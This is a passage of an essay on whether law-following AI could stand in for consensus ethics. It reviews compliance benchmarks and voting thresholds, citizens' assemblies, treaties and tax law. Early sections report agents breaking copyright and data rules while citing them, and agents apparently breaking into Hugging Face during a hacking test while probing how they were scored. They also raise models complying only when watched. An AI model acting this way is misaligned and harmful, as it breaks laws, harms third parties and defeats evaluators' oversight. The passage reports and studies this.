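These percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. The EU results are uncertain because Lichkovski and colleagues had to discard trials in which a model never used the necessary tool, which left only about 30 percent of trials in one category. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so current ones may do better. Still, no model in any of the four tests came close to complying all the time.

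People don't always comply either. Hui and colleagues gave the image tasks to 176 people, who chose copyrighted images 30.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than Claude 4.5 Opus did. People and models responded differently when the instructions mentioned the law. When reminded to respect copyright, people chose a copyrighted image in 0 to 6.6 percent of tasks, depending on the type, while the best models did so in about 10 percent. When told not to worry about licenses, people chose copyrighted images in nearly half of the tasks, but every commercial model violated copyright less often than it did with no instructions about copyright. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mention of licenses may have prompted these models to be careful.

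Many of the agents' violations look like carelessness. In about 45 of the 100 violations that Hui and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the metadata. A plausible explanation, from *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), is that developers reward agents for finishing tasks, so agents learn to neglect whatever isn't scored.

Reminding a model of the law doesn't always help. When Lichkovski and colleagues put the relevant European legislation into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, the model's compliance barely changed. Complying after a reminder may be easier in Copyright-Bench because the metadata explicitly includes each image's protection status, whereas an agent that reads a data protection statute still has to work out which of its actions would violate it.

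### Having the right rule and following it

Few of the violations in the toner experiment happened because the model didn't know the regulation. Okamoto and colleagues collected more than 6,000 violations, and in 96 percent of them the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before breaking it.

A rule against illegal actions also failed to prevent a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that a large group of OpenAI's own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the same month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents broke in during a test of their hacking ability and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

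A gap between law and ethics did not contribute to this. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, most people think it's wrong, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* already prohibited models from taking illegal actions. Adopting either the law or a perfect record of public morality as the standard would only have repeated a rule the agents already had.

Hernandez Delgado objects to law-following AI in general because she sees no technical reason to think a system will follow law more reliably than it follows human values. A capable model may also recognize a test and comply only while someone is watching, so a good score on a legal benchmark could reflect what she calls "performative compliance". She recommends monitoring agents after release and restricting what they can do. These precautions would be just as necessary if law and consensus ethics matched on every point.

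## What would have to hold for law to stand in for consensus ethics

A machine that obeyed every law would follow a community's shared morality only if the laws expressed that morality. Johnston wants law to reflect the agreement of "a significant majority of those affected", and he thinks improving legal systems should take priority over further AI development. Nay also calls for reforms to reduce regulatory capture (an industry's control of the agency meant to regulate it), illegal lobbying, the politicization of courts and agencies, and AI influence on lawmaking.

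### Six conditions

These demands, and the ways law and shared morality differ, suggest six conditions. A real legal system could fail any of them. In the table, a "significant majority" means two-thirds.

| Condition | A legal system fails if |
|---|---|
| The people a rule affects have a say in it | The rule would lose its two-thirds support if people without a vote counted |
| Opinions are informed and freely formed | Many people change their minds after getting accurate information and time to think |
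| The rules in force have broad support | Many of them have less than two-thirds support |
| Lawmakers repeal rules that lose support | Such rules stay in force for years |
| Basic rights limit what a majority may enact | A popular law takes away a basic right and nobody stops it |
| Another standard covers what the law leaves out | That standard gives no answer about legal acts that most people condemn |

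Basic rights are an odd item on this list, because enforcing them can move law further from what people think. The list includes them because a consensus can be terrible, as American support for forced sterilization was in the 1930s.

Nay's reforms would help with the first three conditions, but probably not enough. Businesses and other groups legally spend more than $4 billion a year on registered lobbying of the US federal government. His limit on AI is also hard to apply, because *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) does not specify when a helpful tool becomes a key input to lawmaking.

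Johnston suggests stronger measures, including legal limits on how much wealth and power people, companies, states and AI systems may accumulate. Such limits might do more for equal influence than a crackdown on bribery. But wealthy donors already influence the legislature that would have to pass them.

### Broad support against easy repeal

A country could try to guarantee broad support for its laws by requiring a two-thirds vote for every change. Suppose 70 percent of its people support a ban on Sunday trading, and the ban passes. Forty years later only 34 percent support it, but the ban stays because the 66 percent who favor repeal are just short of two-thirds.

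If any change to the law needs a share *q* of the votes, a new law needs support of at least *q*, but an existing one survives with anything above 1 − *q*. When support lies between those two figures, the outcome depends on which law was in place first, not on what people now think. This range runs from 33 to 67 percent under a two-thirds rule and from 25 to 75 percent under a three-quarters rule. It disappears under simple majority rule, but then a law can pass with 51 percent support, which is far from consensus.

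Ireland's votes on abortion show how a two-thirds rule could let about a third of voters keep a law that the rest want to remove. In 1983, 66.9 percent of voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which recognized the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (text reproduced in Carolan (2017), *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). In May 2018, voters removed it by 1,429,981 votes to 723,632, or 66.4 percent, according to Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. Irish referendums need only a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the amendment would still have passed in 1983, but the repeal would have failed by 5,761 votes.

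The vote that October to repeal the offense of blasphemy would have failed by a wider margin. Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-seventh Amendment of the Constitution* records 951,650 votes for repeal and 515,808 against, or about 65 percent in favor.

One way to keep bans from lasting long after their consensus has gone is to make every ban expire after ten years unless two-thirds vote to renew it. But 35 percent of the country could then end a limit on river pollution that 65 percent wanted to keep. Expiry also works only where people can manage without the rule. If inheritance law lapsed, nobody would know who owned a dead person's house.

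Protecting basic rights also conflicts with keeping laws open to repeal, because countries usually protect these rights by making them hard to change, which makes mistakes hard to correct too. Supporters of Ireland's Eighth Amendment believed it protected a basic right that no majority should remove, while opponents believed it violated women's basic rights. People therefore had to agree about abortion before they could agree on whether the 2018 vote to repeal the amendment met the condition about rights.

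### Buchanan and Tullock on near-unanimity

Johnston doesn't explain why a significant majority is better than a bare one. Buchanan and Tullock give a reason in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask what voting rule a rational person would choose for her community before she knows which decisions it will face.

She has to weigh two kinds of cost and should pick the rule with the lowest total. External costs are the harm she can expect from decisions that go against her. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because she can veto anything. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first, since a group that needs only half its members can replace anyone who asks for too much. They rise steeply near unanimity, because each person whose consent is essential can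 hold out for a bigger share.

The figures below are invented, for a town of 100 people.

| People who must agree | Decision cost | External cost, ordinary services | Total | External cost, basic rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 25 | **35** | 300 | 310 |
| 67 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 200 | 225 |
| 90 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 40 | **100** |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A simple majority is best for deciding when to collect the garbage, but not whether the town may take someone's house. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a person would want nearly everyone to agree before the community changes human or property rights it has already defined and accepted. Their example is a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a piece of land and may need the consent of nearly all the neighbors. In *The Costs of Decision-Making* they treat decision costs as the only rational economic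 reason to settle for less than unanimity.

This argument works only for people whose rights the law already recognizes. If changes to property rights had required near-unanimity in 1860, American slaveholders could have blocked abolition indefinitely. Buchanan and Tullock could answer that enslaved people had never accepted those property rights, so the starting point wasn't legitimate. But then someone has to judge which existing rights deserve protection, and the cost curves provide no basis for that judgment. *The Rule of Unanimity* does recognize that failing to act together can leave people bearing a cost, but a veto lets the people who benefit from inaction decide whether it continues.

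### Schwartzberg on the minority veto

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that simple majority rule should be the default in a democracy. She writes that early supermajority rules, notably in papal elections, relaxed a unanimity requirement that let one stubborn or mistaken elector block a decision. People only later saw them as a cure for the faults of majority rule. Their defenders now say they keep institutions stable, encourage consensus and protect vulnerable minorities.

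Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules favor existing law and give some citizens' judgments more weight than others'. *More on Supermajority Rules*, on the website Law & Liberty, replies that they treat voters identically, since each person has one vote whichever side she takes. That is true before anyone knows who wants change, but once people have taken sides, a two-thirds rule makes one vote against a proposal count as much as two votes for it.

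She also doubts that a veto protects the right minorities. Her examples include a gay couple in California who had to abandon their wedding plans in November 2008, when 52.3 percent of voters approved an amendment against same-sex marriage. A two-thirds rule would have defeated that amendment and let the couple marry. But it would also have defeated Ireland's 2015 amendment allowing same-sex marriage, which won 62.1 percent of the vote (1,201,607 to 734,300), according to Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*. Whether a supermajority rule helps a minority depends on whether the existing law already favors it. Schwartzberg points out that United States senators used the filibuster to block civil rights bills.

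Schwartzberg doesn't want constitutions to change with every election, so she recommends "complex majoritarianism", procedures that give people time to form a considered view and then let a majority decide. One is to require two majority votes in the legislature, some time apart, before ratification. The legal scholar Eric Posner (Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*) objects that this brings back the bias toward existing law that she criticizes. He is right, but the bias is milder, because a lasting majority of 55 percent can win two majority votes, while it could never win under a two-thirds rule.

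In an interview with the CMC Forum, Schwartzberg said that a strong bias toward existing law is important for certain constitutional fundamentals, and that people could propose different thresholds for different kinds of rule. Buchanan and Tullock also wanted different thresholds, so they and Schwartzberg disagree more about how many rules are fundamental than about whether to protect those rules. For Johnston's purposes, Schwartzberg has the better case on ordinary law, because under a general two-thirds rule statutes would reflect old agreements rather than current ones.

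### How Ireland's assembly was chosen and how it voted

Voting rules only count opinions. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens is supposed to improve those opinions first, by giving its members the evidence and time that most voters lack. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set up such an assembly in 2016 and made the Eighth Amendment its first topic.

The Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. According to its *Selection of members*, a polling company randomly chose places across 15 regions, and its interviewers recruited registered voters there to fill quotas for age, gender and social class. Nobody could apply to join, and interviewers couldn't recruit friends or family together. They also turned away anyone who had campaigned for a group on one of the assembly's topics, but not people who had only expressed an opinion.

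In testimony published by the Oireachtas (2017), Laffoy told a parliamentary committee that over five weekends members had heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and representative groups, and six women affected by the amendment. The public had sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) adds that the organizers livestreamed the proceedings.

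In April 2017 the members voted by secret ballot on a series of questions:

- 87 percent voted against keeping the constitutional provision in full.
- 56 percent wanted to replace or amend it, rather than simply delete it.
- 57 percent wanted the new text to let parliament legislate on abortion.
- 64 percent thought abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, though they differed about time limits.

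In December 2017, a parliamentary committee concluded that the Eighth Amendment should be removed (Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). In the referendum five months later, 39 of the 40 constituencies voted to remove it (RTÉ, *Referendum results at a glance*, 2018). Parliament then made abortion lawful on request in the first 12 weeks.

The close match between the assembly's 64 percent and the referendum's 66.4 percent is partly luck, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that 99 people can represent a country. The assembly voted on when abortion should be lawful, while the country voted on whether to let parliament decide. The assembly was also small, with only 95 members due to attend in April. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the votes of 56 and 57 percent could easily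 have gone the other way with different members.

It is also unclear how much the deliberation changed. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* cites an *Irish Times* poll from the month before, in which 16 percent of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was. Among assembly members, who had spent weekends studying the subject, 13 percent did. The similarity is reassuring about public opinion, but it makes the assembly look less like the cause of the result. Its main effect may have been on politicians, who had avoided the question for years and now had evidence that voters wouldn't punish them for raising it.

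Selection had some problems too. Over the assembly's life the organizers replaced 53 members, 20 of whom had never attended. In early 2018 Laffoy removed seven new members after learning that they hadn't been recruited by the agreed method. They had joined after the abortion votes, so they didn't affect the results. Excluding campaigners probably made the discussion calmer, but it also left out some of the people who cared most.

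Even the referendum met the requirement of a significant majority only among people who cast a valid vote. Of them, 66 percent voted to remove the amendment, compared with 42 percent of all registered voters. Johnston doesn't say how to count people who don't vote.

### Assemblies that didn't change the law

The Canadian province of British Columbia had used a similar process in 2004 to consider how to elect its legislature. Schwartzberg recounts that 160 citizens spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, attended public hearings, and deliberated for six more weekends. They recommended the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. The government had required the proposal to win 60 percent of the provincial vote and a majority in 60 percent of districts. In May 2005 the proposal won in 77 of 79 districts but failed because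 it received only 57.7 percent of the vote.

This looks like an injustice to the majority, and Schwartzberg treats it as one. But when the province voted again in 2009, only 39 percent supported the proposal. The cautious rule had prevented a change that most voters opposed four years later. Requiring two majority votes some years apart would also have prevented it, without giving 40 percent of voters a permanent veto.

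France's climate convention failed in a different way. In 2020 its 150 randomly chosen members made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected three outright, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many others. One of the three would have lowered the speed limit on motorways from 130 to 110 kilometers per hour. Polls suggested most of the public opposed it too.

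The proposed French speed limit shows that informed opinion and broad support can conflict. Adopting it might have brought the law closer to what French people would think after months of study, but further from what they thought at the time. Ireland did not face this choice because its assembly and its public agreed.

### Human rights treaties

Assemblies work within one country, but an AI system may serve people in every country. Human rights treaties look like the nearest thing to a worldwide consensus. Johnston cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of law that states its core values, including freedom, equality and humane treatment. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Every UN member state except the United States has since joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

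However, many of the governments that made these agreements were dictatorships. In 1948 much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule, so a large part of the world's population had no representative in the negotiations. Governments can also ratify a treaty but opt out of parts of it. Saudi Arabia joined the treaty on discrimination against women with a reservation that it would not be bound where the treaty conflicts with Islamic law, so it is unclear how much of the treaty it agreed to.

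Agreement on a treaty also weakens when someone applies it. Nigeria has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy. In 1994 the committee that monitors the covenant decided, in a case against Australia, that punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults violates this right. Nigeria still punishes them with up to 14 years in prison, and nearly all the Nigerians in Pew's survey called homosexuality morally wrong. Nigerian law therefore matches Nigerian opinion but conflicts with the committee's reading of a treaty Nigeria accepted, so an agent in Lagos can't follow both the law and that reading.

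The ban on torture is a better candidate. In a 2014 survey of 21 countries for Amnesty International, 82 percent of respondents wanted clear laws against torture. But 36 percent thought torture could sometimes be justified to get information that may protect the public, an exception the treaty forbids.

Treaties are weaker evidence of what people everywhere believe than their membership lists suggest. They are more useful as a limit on national majorities, because people outside the country helped to write them. A treaty against torture, for example, is useful when a frightened public wants to torture someone.

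### Criminal law and tax law compared

A single legal system can meet the conditions more fully in one body of law than in another. The table compares two bodies of law in typical democracies. "Core crimes" means serious violence, theft and fraud.

| Condition | Core crimes | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| A say for those affected | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Informed, free opinion | Met in clear cases | Often not met |
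| Broad support | Met for the bans, not for sentences | Met for having taxes, not for most details |
| Repeal when support is lost | Rarely tested | Varies by country |
| Limits from basic rights | Mostly met | Partly met |
| Another standard for the gaps | Needed | Needed |

For law to stand in for consensus ethics, the people it binds would need a say in it. Some people bound by criminal law can't vote, including foreigners, children and many prisoners. This matters little for robbery, because they don't want to be robbed either, so counting them would hardly change the majority. It matters more for tax law, because lowering one person's taxes can raise another's. The residents of Washington, D.C., about 700,000 people, pay federal income tax without a voting member of Congress. Future taxpayers will also have to repay money that today's voters borrow.

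For law to stand in for consensus ethics, the public opinion it follows would have to be informed. People know that beating a stranger is wrong without being briefed, but their views on tax can depend on facts they don't know. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko et al., 2015) reports that telling some Americans how few estates pay the federal estate tax doubled their support for it. A poll of people who don't know that fact is therefore a poor guide to considered opinion, and so is a statute that follows the poll.

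**Broad support.** Nearly everyone supports the bans on murder and theft, but no particular punishment has such broad support. Most people also accept that a state needs taxes and that everyone should pay a fair share. Johnston would put these ideas in the core of tax law. Suppose the government needs $22,000 from two people, one earning $20,000 and the other $200,000. A flat tax of 10 percent takes $2,000 from the first and $20,000 from the second. A tax of 12.2 percent on income above $20,000 takes nothing from the first and about $22,000 from the second. Supporters of either plan can call it fair, so an interpreter who consulted the core would still have to look up the rates.

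**Repeal.** The ban on murder has never lost public support, so nobody knows how quickly a legislature would react if it did. The boundaries of core crimes are a better test, and legislatures have a worse record there. English law held for centuries that a husband couldn't be guilty of raping his wife, and judges, rather than Parliament, abandoned the rule in 1991. Tax law sometimes does better. British income tax expires every year unless Parliament renews it, so it can't survive through neglect, although members vote on it as part of a large package. In the United States, according to Schwartzberg, sixteen states require a supermajority to raise taxes. If a simple majority can cut a tax but restoring it takes two-thirds, a temporary majority can lock in a low rate that most people later want to raise.

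A murder suspect has a basic right to a fair trial even if the whole country wants him in prison. Tax law has weaker protections. Constitutions often forbid taxes that single out a race or religion, but courts usually let legislatures decide how heavy a tax may be.

**Filling the gaps.** An AI system that avoided only the core crimes could still lie to its user's friends. One that followed only the tax code could move a client's profits through three countries to avoid all tax. Since 2013 Britain has tried to close this gap with a general rule against abusive tax schemes. A scheme is abusive if no one could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. An agent applying that rule has to judge what reasonable people would accept, so on this point British tax law relies on the public's standards instead of replacing them.
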